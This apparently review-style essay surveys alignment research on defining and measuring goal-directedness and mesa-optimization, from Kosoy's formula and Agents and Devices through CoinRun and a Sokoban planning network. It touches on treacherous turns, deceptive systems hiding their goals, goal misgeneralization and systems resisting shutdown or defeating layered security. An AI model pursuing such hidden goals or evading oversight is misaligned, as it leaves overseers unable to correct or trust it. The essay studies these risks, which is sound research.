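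The *D*<sub>KL</sub> term is infinite if ζ rules out any world that ζ₀ allows, so nobody can raise the score by choosing a prior that fits only one world. This matches Kosoy's view that an agent must cope with many possible universes.

The reviewers noticed that nothing stops the complexity of π from growing with *g*. In fact, a high score requires a complex policy. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so *g* can't be larger than *K*(π). A short program that played perfect chess by checking every line would therefore get a low score however long it ran, which is odd for a measure of goal-directedness.

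| Test | Intentional stance | Utility version | Ngo's criteria | Kosoy's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Doesn't say what a goal is | Simple utility functions, but "simple" needs defining | Goals in terms of the system's own concepts, which are hard to identify | A utility function and a prior |
| Explainability | Built in | Built in | Good | Clear only if *g* is infinite |
| Generalization | Good | As for the stance | Good | Good, for a fixed goal |
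| Far-sightedness | Not covered | Not covered | Explicit, under scale | Not covered |
| Competence | Fits | Fits | Fits | Efficiency rises with *g* |

The reviewers thought the utility version and Kosoy's formula were the most promising. They complained that Ngo's criteria focus more on how goal-directedness arises than on what a goal-directed system will do.

They also compared goal-directedness with Flint's optimizing systems. Flint had counted goal-directed agents as optimizing systems, but they concluded that neither class contains the other. A beginner playing a grandmaster is trying to win, yet the game doesn't tend towards the beginner's victory, so a goal-directed system need not form an optimizing system. Conversely, the square-root program and the growing tree are optimizing systems, but they can hardly be said to pass all five tests for goal-directedness.

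### When is a goal the better explanation?

Suppose a robot makes 20 moves on a grid of 1,024 cells, each in one of four directions. Listing the moves takes 40 bits, at 2 bits per move. Naming one cell as the goal takes 10 bits, plus the bits needed to describe a planner that finds a shortest path. The goal and planner together are the shorter explanation if the planner can be described in fewer than 30 bits.

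That holds only if there is a single shortest path. If the goal is ten cells up and ten to the right on an open grid, there are 184,756 shortest paths, and specifying which one the robot took needs another 17.5 bits. The description of the planner then has to be shorter than 12.5 bits. But the planner needs to be described only once, so the saving grows over many trips to different goals. A mechanical rule can also be much shorter than a list of moves. If the robot goes around in a small square, "turn left at every step" is shorter than either the list or the description of the planner.

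Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into an experiment. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons, and calculated whether an observer should regard it as an agent or a device. A device follows a fixed rule that depends on its last move and on what is in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with occasional mistakes. Both hypotheses start out equally probable, so by Bayes' rule

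$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g},$$

where *M<sub>g</sub>* and *M<sub>d</sub>* are the probabilities of the observed moves if the triangle is an agent or a device. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each, so the lower number is the better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
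| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changed balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of an agent (roughly 98,000 to one) than the direct trip to the magenta one (roughly 940 to one). The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because the observer allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent score is 92.14 and the triangle counts as a device. The classification therefore depends on which explanations the observer considers, as Orseau and colleagues intended when they called their definition relative. The method classifies random movement as a device, fairly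 confidently, because it has no third option.

Shimi reviewed the paper in August 2021 and called it a valuable first step. He objected that a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so would explain any behavior perfectly. The formulas avoid this because an agent with several equally good moves divides its probability among them. With a constant reward, each of the four directions gets a probability of at most a quarter, so the explanation is no better than a list of the moves.

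Shimi's other criticisms are stronger. The experiment used four hand-picked goals, which leaves open how to search a large space of goals. The agents also erred only at random, whereas a mediocre chess player makes systematic mistakes because of false beliefs about the game.

### Where should a definition start?

Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, disagreed with the review's method. He wanted a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and he held that the arguments are wrong if no such definition exists. Shimi replied that proving that none exists would be extremely hard, and that it seemed easier to make the intuitions precise first and then check whether the arguments hold.

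The day after the review appeared, Shimi explained why he had stopped working backwards from the arguments. Stephen Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any goal has reason to improve itself and become more rational. As far as Shimi could tell, the argument relies only on the premise that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goal. But that was the idea he was trying to define, so the argument gave him no further guidance.

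Kokotajlo still worried that testing definitions against intuitions might rule out ones that work well for the risk arguments. Shimi agreed that a definition could drop some intuitions if it served those arguments.

Ngo doubted that agency has an exact definition, any more than tables or democracy do. He proposed treating it as a cluster of traits, asking which traits make AI dangerous, and designing training to prevent those. Shimi accepted that Ngo's view undermined his distinction between working forwards from intuitions and backwards from arguments.

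Ngo also wanted a definition that would let researchers predict how goal-directed a system will be from how it is trained, rather than one for making predictions about an existing system from its past behavior. No artificial general intelligence existed to observe, a deceptive system's behavior can mislead, and if a system turns out to be dangerous, its makers need to know what in its training caused that. Shimi thought researchers needed a definition they could check before they could study how training produces goal-directedness. Ngo answered that the definition and the study of training have to develop together, with researchers using examples to correct a tentative definition. The review's own tests came about in roughly that way, though most of its examples were not trained systems.

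*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, which Shimi published in August 2021, revisited his original claim. He called his earlier writing on it confused, and said that researchers need not avoid ascribing beliefs and desires to systems or ignore what is inside them. He had also come to see more value in asking what a system could justifiably believe, given its training data and learning algorithm, which brought him closer to Ngo. He still held that the first task is to work out which behaviors are typical of goal-directed systems. He argued that even a structural definition matters because of the behavior that the structure produces.

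A commenter pointed out that a goal-directed system could temporarily imitate any behavior to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. This defends the definition but is little help to someone deciding whether to trust the system before then. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Shah complained more broadly that the essay understated how far the stance falls short of what AI alignment needs.

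### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

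$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had time to learn this. If it switches to going left, it was choosing its direction because of where that leads. An experimenter can make the same test with the ice. If the mouse now slips three times out of four, it should aim away from the cheese.

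By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy, because nothing in the policy changes after training. A language model with fixed parameters would still seem to pass if its prompt described a change and it acted accordingly.

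The definition improves on *Agents and Devices* when a system makes only one choice between two options, because a single bit leaves nothing to compress. It also addresses the question that Flint had dropped, which part of a system is the agent. But it requires someone to specify the variables and be able to change the mechanisms by which they work. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, includes the objection that two causal models of essentially the same mouse can get different verdicts, depending on whether the modeler draws these mechanisms as separate variables. Their own measure, the mouse-and-cheese one mentioned earlier, uses ordinary causal models instead and gives a degree of goal-directedness rather than a yes or no.

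### Measuring it in practice

Rajcic and Søgaard concluded in 2025 that no such measure is objective, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their example of a mouse with no cheese is a weak objection, because the 2024 measure gives every behavior in that maze a score of zero, which seems right. Their stronger example has two mice that compete for the cheese and watch each other. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, the other must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's decision then depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That makes the measure impractical for AI systems that deal with people and with one another, though a quantity can be hard to compute and still be objective.

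Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how far a model uses the abilities it has. Shah was one of the authors. Their score is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimeters and the best pair 17. Suppose a model measures blocks accurately enough, when that is its only task, to build towers averaging 16.8 centimeters, but its towers average 15.9. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair, 0.9, divided by the gain its accuracy would allow, 1.8, which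 gives 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of its ability, so the measure separates goal-directedness from ability, much as the 2021 review had tried to do with ideal accomplishment.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. A low score could also mean a model is bad at combining subtasks, an ability the separate tests don't measure. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

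Other researchers look inside the models. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of systems that had learned from either sparse or frequent rewards. They assumed that sparse rewards produce more goal-directed systems, and the classifiers can be no better than that assumption. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes of an agent's internal representations with tests of whether its behavior holds up when its environment changes or its tasks have several goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to find out whether it contains a mechanism that stores a goal or merely appears to have one.

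## Does a mesa-optimizer have to search internally?

Under the 2019 definition, a trained model is a mesa-optimizer only if it searches through options and scores them against an objective it explicitly represents. Soon after the paper appeared, Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimization" for two different things, and that the paper covered only one.

### Selection and control

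Selection means trying out and scoring many options, then keeping the best. A program that works this way can discard bad candidates, losing nothing but time, because only the final output matters. Control means steering along the single path actually taken. A heat-seeking missile gets one flight, every turn affects what it can do next, and the full result is known too late to use.

This makes control harder to measure than selection. In selection, the options and the score are given, so anyone can compare the output with a randomly chosen option. To apply Yudkowsky's measure, which counts bits of optimization, to a missile, someone has to decide which other flights it could have made.

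Demski went through five cases:

| Case | Responds to feedback? | Explicitly represents a target? | Searches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No |
| Plant | Yes, in complex ways | Not apparently | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, in a simple model of the world | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition. A missile may keep track of where its target is, but if it calculates its course from a formula, it has no mesa-objective. Demski thought things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. He said that different distinctions may matter for different risks, not that the definition was wrong. A controller that never searches might still push hard towards a bad outcome, but he didn't expect it to plan a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough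 to stop behaving well.

The chess program uses both kinds of optimization. It is a controller during the game, since every move counts, and it chooses each move by selecting among imagined continuations. Its search can only be as good as its model of the game, but its success as a controller depends on the real game.

Demski tried to sharpen the distinction between selection and control, for example by asking whether only the end result matters or every step does. Natural selection doesn't fit this test because it is clearly selection, yet it works on living populations at every step. He came to suspect that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused.

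### Barnett's key-seeking network

Later in 2019, Matthew Barnett wrote *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* because he thought humans, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, fail the definition. When a person decides something, he wrote, the brain usually compares three or four alternatives at most, so heuristics have already narrowed the options before any comparison begins. He also doubted that anyone could extract a consistent objective from a human brain.

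His other example was a simple neural network that moves around a maze and earns rewards by using keys to open chests. Going to the nearest key works well in training, so the network learns to move towards a key if one is in sight and otherwise follow the wall. It doesn't search, but in a maze with many keys and hardly any chests, it would competently pursue keys it didn't need.

Barnett admitted that the network makes a selection at its last layer, where it gives each possible move a number and takes the highest. This comes close to meeting the definition if read literally, but the network has no objective from which it works out the scores. The definition also doesn't say how many options a system must consider to count as searching, which matters for humans as well.

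Barnett preferred to talk about malign generalization. This happens when a system trained to do one thing does something else once people use it, and the result is so bad that they would rather it had failed completely. The term applies regardless of what goes on inside the system.

Evan Hubinger replied that this was one of the major open questions about inner alignment. He thought, but wasn't certain, that all the models he worried about most do internal search, at least as much as humans do. If so, researchers might be able to separate a model into parts and work on its objective directly. Barnett worried that researchers might build tools for finding an explicit objective in networks that don't have one.

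Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was happy to drop the part of its framework that claims agents are optimizers. He distinguished this from the claim that an agent's goals generally differ from the reward it was trained on. The second claim requires only that we can distinguish a system's goal from the standard by which training selected the system. It makes sense even if having a goal depends only on how we interpret behavior. Mikulik still wanted to talk about goals, because he expected a solution would have to use the structure of agents, which the term "malign generalization" leaves out.

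Rohin Shah distinguished three levels of worry. In the most general, the model generalizes badly in any way at all. In the middle one, it generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal other than the base objective. In the most specific, it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah worried about the middle level, and complained that most readers of the 2019 paper seemed to worry about the most specific one. Mikulik agreed, and admitted that he often used "mesa-optimizer" for the middle level himself.

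One commenter was not convinced that humans are dangerous without explicit search, arguing that the 9/11 attackers, for example, must have searched through possible plans. They asked Barnett for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization, and Barnett conceded that he hadn't adequately argued the point.

Another commenter compared three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol reads and socializes, though she would walk out if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour studying the guards and planning his escape. He resembles Carol psychologically, but to a prison architect he is much more like Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently. Carol then stays inside with a probability of 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999 percent. But this calculation doesn't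 apply to Bob, because he will look for a plan that breaks all five layers at once.

This is a good answer to Barnett's point about humans, because it shows that a system can be dangerous even if explicit search explains only a small part of its behavior. It doesn't answer his point about the key-seeking network, which never searches. That network is more like Carol, and whether systems like it can do serious harm depends on how many easy opportunities people leave them.

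### Definitions without search

Shah offered a replacement in June 2020, in response to Alex Flint's essay. Under his definition, an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment creates an optimizing system, one that heads for a target despite disturbances. An AI is more general if it solves more tasks, and more varied ones. Shah argued that deep learning would need too much data to reach human level on every task separately, since it would have to relearn how the world works each time. So if deep learning leads to an artificial general intelligence, training must have produced a new optimizing system that can handle new tasks itself.

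Shah said that as these systems become more general, they also become robust to more kinds of disturbance, which may include people trying to turn them off. This gives an argument for risk that doesn't depend on search or a mesa-objective. Shah acknowledged that the framework doesn't account for what a system is trying to do. A commenter asked about a giant predictive model with a hand-written interface that consults it to carry out tasks. The two together might be generally intelligent, though neither would be an optimizing system alone. Shah said he meant the whole system. He disliked the 2019 definition of mesa-optimization and usually took the term to mean that running the model performs a computation that does "reasoning".

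In August 2020 Demski returned to the subject after a report that some trained agents seemed to have learned how to learn. They kept getting better at a task after their parameters had stopped changing, so the new learning had to be stored in their temporary activity. Some readers took this as evidence of mesa-optimization. One skeptic replied that an agent choosing among images could do the same without evaluating any plans, if 90 percent of the time it picked the image that had recently given the most reward and otherwise picked at random.

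Demski therefore distinguished mesa-search, where the trained model searches, from mesa-control, where it steers towards a goal without searching. He thought mesa-controllers were not necessarily safer, even though they don't plan using a model of the world. His counterexample was a learned learning algorithm, which can adapt to new situations and behave in clever ways that nobody saw in training, whether or not it searches.

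He also showed how hard it is to say when a model has learned to learn. Suppose a model predicts the weather in a place where rain makes more rain likely. After one rainy day it predicts rain better, which looks like learning from a single example, though it is only applying a fixed pattern. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the model needs something closer to a general learning method, and there is no obvious point where applying a pattern becomes learning.

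Shah objected that the report provided essentially no evidence that networks contain search algorithms, and that any intelligent system has to use its observations to decide what to do. Demski agreed that the evidence was slight. He cared about where a system falls between recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one. The closer a system is to learning, the less its training limits what it may do, and he saw no reason why AI systems would stop moving in that direction.

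### CoinRun and the two accounts of inner alignment

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and several collaborators trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so the agents had no way to learn which one mattered.

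Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), presented their experiments as the first explicit demonstrations of agents that keep their abilities in new situations but pursue the wrong objective, which is Shah's middle level of worry. The researchers did not claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, since an agent could behave this way whether it planned its route or had only learned to move right.

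In June 2021 members of the group contrasted two accounts of the problem. The objective-focused account follows the 2019 paper in dividing it into outer and inner alignment. In the generalization-focused account, which came largely from Shah, the task is to get good behavior in training and then make sure the model never behaves catastrophically anywhere else.

One argument for the second account is that a base objective can't affect a model through situations that never come up in training, so a reward function that correctly favors the coin everywhere would have produced the same CoinRun agents. Another is that behavior alone doesn't reveal an objective. As Shah had shown in 2018, any complete pattern of behavior perfectly fits some objective, and a limited set of observations fits many. But the second account also needs some notion of a goal, because it has to distinguish an agent that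 runs past the coin from one that falls into a pit. Its supporters conceded that losing a skill can't be sharply distinguished from pursuing something else.

Hubinger reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* he called the wider problem objective robustness, and a model can be objective robust without being inner aligned. The disagreement was partly substantive. According to *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Hubinger expected the most important catastrophes to be intentional, that is, to come from a misaligned objective, while the generalization-focused account relies less on that assumption.

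### Does training favor search?

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argued that training is biased towards simple models, and that a search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it produces. For example, storing the rules of chess and a way to look ahead takes much less space than storing a good reply to every position.

Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that gradient descent favors parameters that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation, for instance at most 50 steps in a row, rather than short programs. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive, but short programs can be extremely slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items. Computation that a network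 uses for search isn't available for a better policy, so Vendrov expected something more like a bundle of heuristics.

He allowed for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcuts to learn. Search would then have little disadvantage, and simplicity could decide whether a model searches. His argument also doesn't apply to control, and he accepted that very capable controllers might be just as deadly as searchers.

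John Wentworth understood search differently, as a process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. On this view, listing possible actions one by one is just a very inefficient way to search. Good general methods break a problem into subproblems and use heuristics that work in many areas. He developed this reply in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), arguing from these heuristics and from the way a search can call on further searches.

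Vendrov answered that people may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities when solving a problem, which he called "not very search-like". He also pointed out that Wentworth's description would cover Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of equations that computes the answer directly. So they disagreed less about what training produces than it first seemed. Vendrov's argument is plausible for processes that examine huge numbers of candidates, but it is weak against the efficient problem-solving Wentworth had in mind.

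The Go and chess program AlphaZero is also hard to classify. It considers tens of thousands of positions before each move, but it also contains a network trained to predict what that search will choose. Vendrov guessed that this network doesn't search when it runs alone, though it might make the same mistakes as a system that does.

*Searching for Search* (2022) found that it is unclear what search is when you consider everything that might qualify. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a follow-up published in 2024 but mostly written two years earlier, suggested that looking for search inside networks might not be worth the effort. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* likewise considers it very hard to tell, for most networks, whether they are optimizing.

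### What researchers found inside trained networks

In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to run gradient descent on examples in their input. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and the task is to predict *y* for a new *x*. A simple model predicts *wx*. If *w* starts at 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives the prediction

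$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i\, x).$$

A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, can calculate this. It compares the new *x* with each earlier *xᵢ* and adds up the *yᵢ*, weighting each by the result of its comparison. Later layers can take further steps. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2.

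The network meets part of the 2019 definition because it improves a candidate according to an objective, the squared error. But the objective is present only as the update rule, and the network works on one candidate for a few steps. Vendrov had said he wouldn't call five steps of gradient descent very search-like. The network also has no goal beyond making a good prediction.

A network that plays Sokoban is a better match. In this puzzle game the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. It learned from rewards alone on 900,000 levels, with no built-in planning procedure. It often paces around before touching a box, and it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before its first move.

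*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of what happens inside the network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a certain direction. Together these channels hold the plan. Wiping what they had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

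The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. It extends each path straight by default and turns when it can't. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it so another route can replace it. When the researchers forced the numbers at one wall to be positive, the network planned a path straight through it. If two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both paths stayed active.

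So the network generates candidate plans using some knowledge of what each move does, abandons those that fail and chooses among the rest. This satisfies the search part of the 2019 definition fairly well. It also fits Vendrov's exception for mazes, since Sokoban levels offer few shortcuts. It is not general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, because the network can solve only one kind of problem.

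It is less clear that the network has an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to a value function, an estimate of how good each move is. But these numbers don't record how long a path is, even though training deducts 0.1 points for every step. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. The network therefore chooses between paths by the strength of their signals rather than by separately calculating what each path would achieve. In their slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they list "sort of a value function" among their findings and call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

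That label is reasonable if a system can represent its objective so loosely. But the network's departure from its training reward is harmless, so the network isn't an example of a model using search to pursue a dangerous goal. The CoinRun agents did pursue the wrong goal, but nobody showed that they search. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize for a goal.
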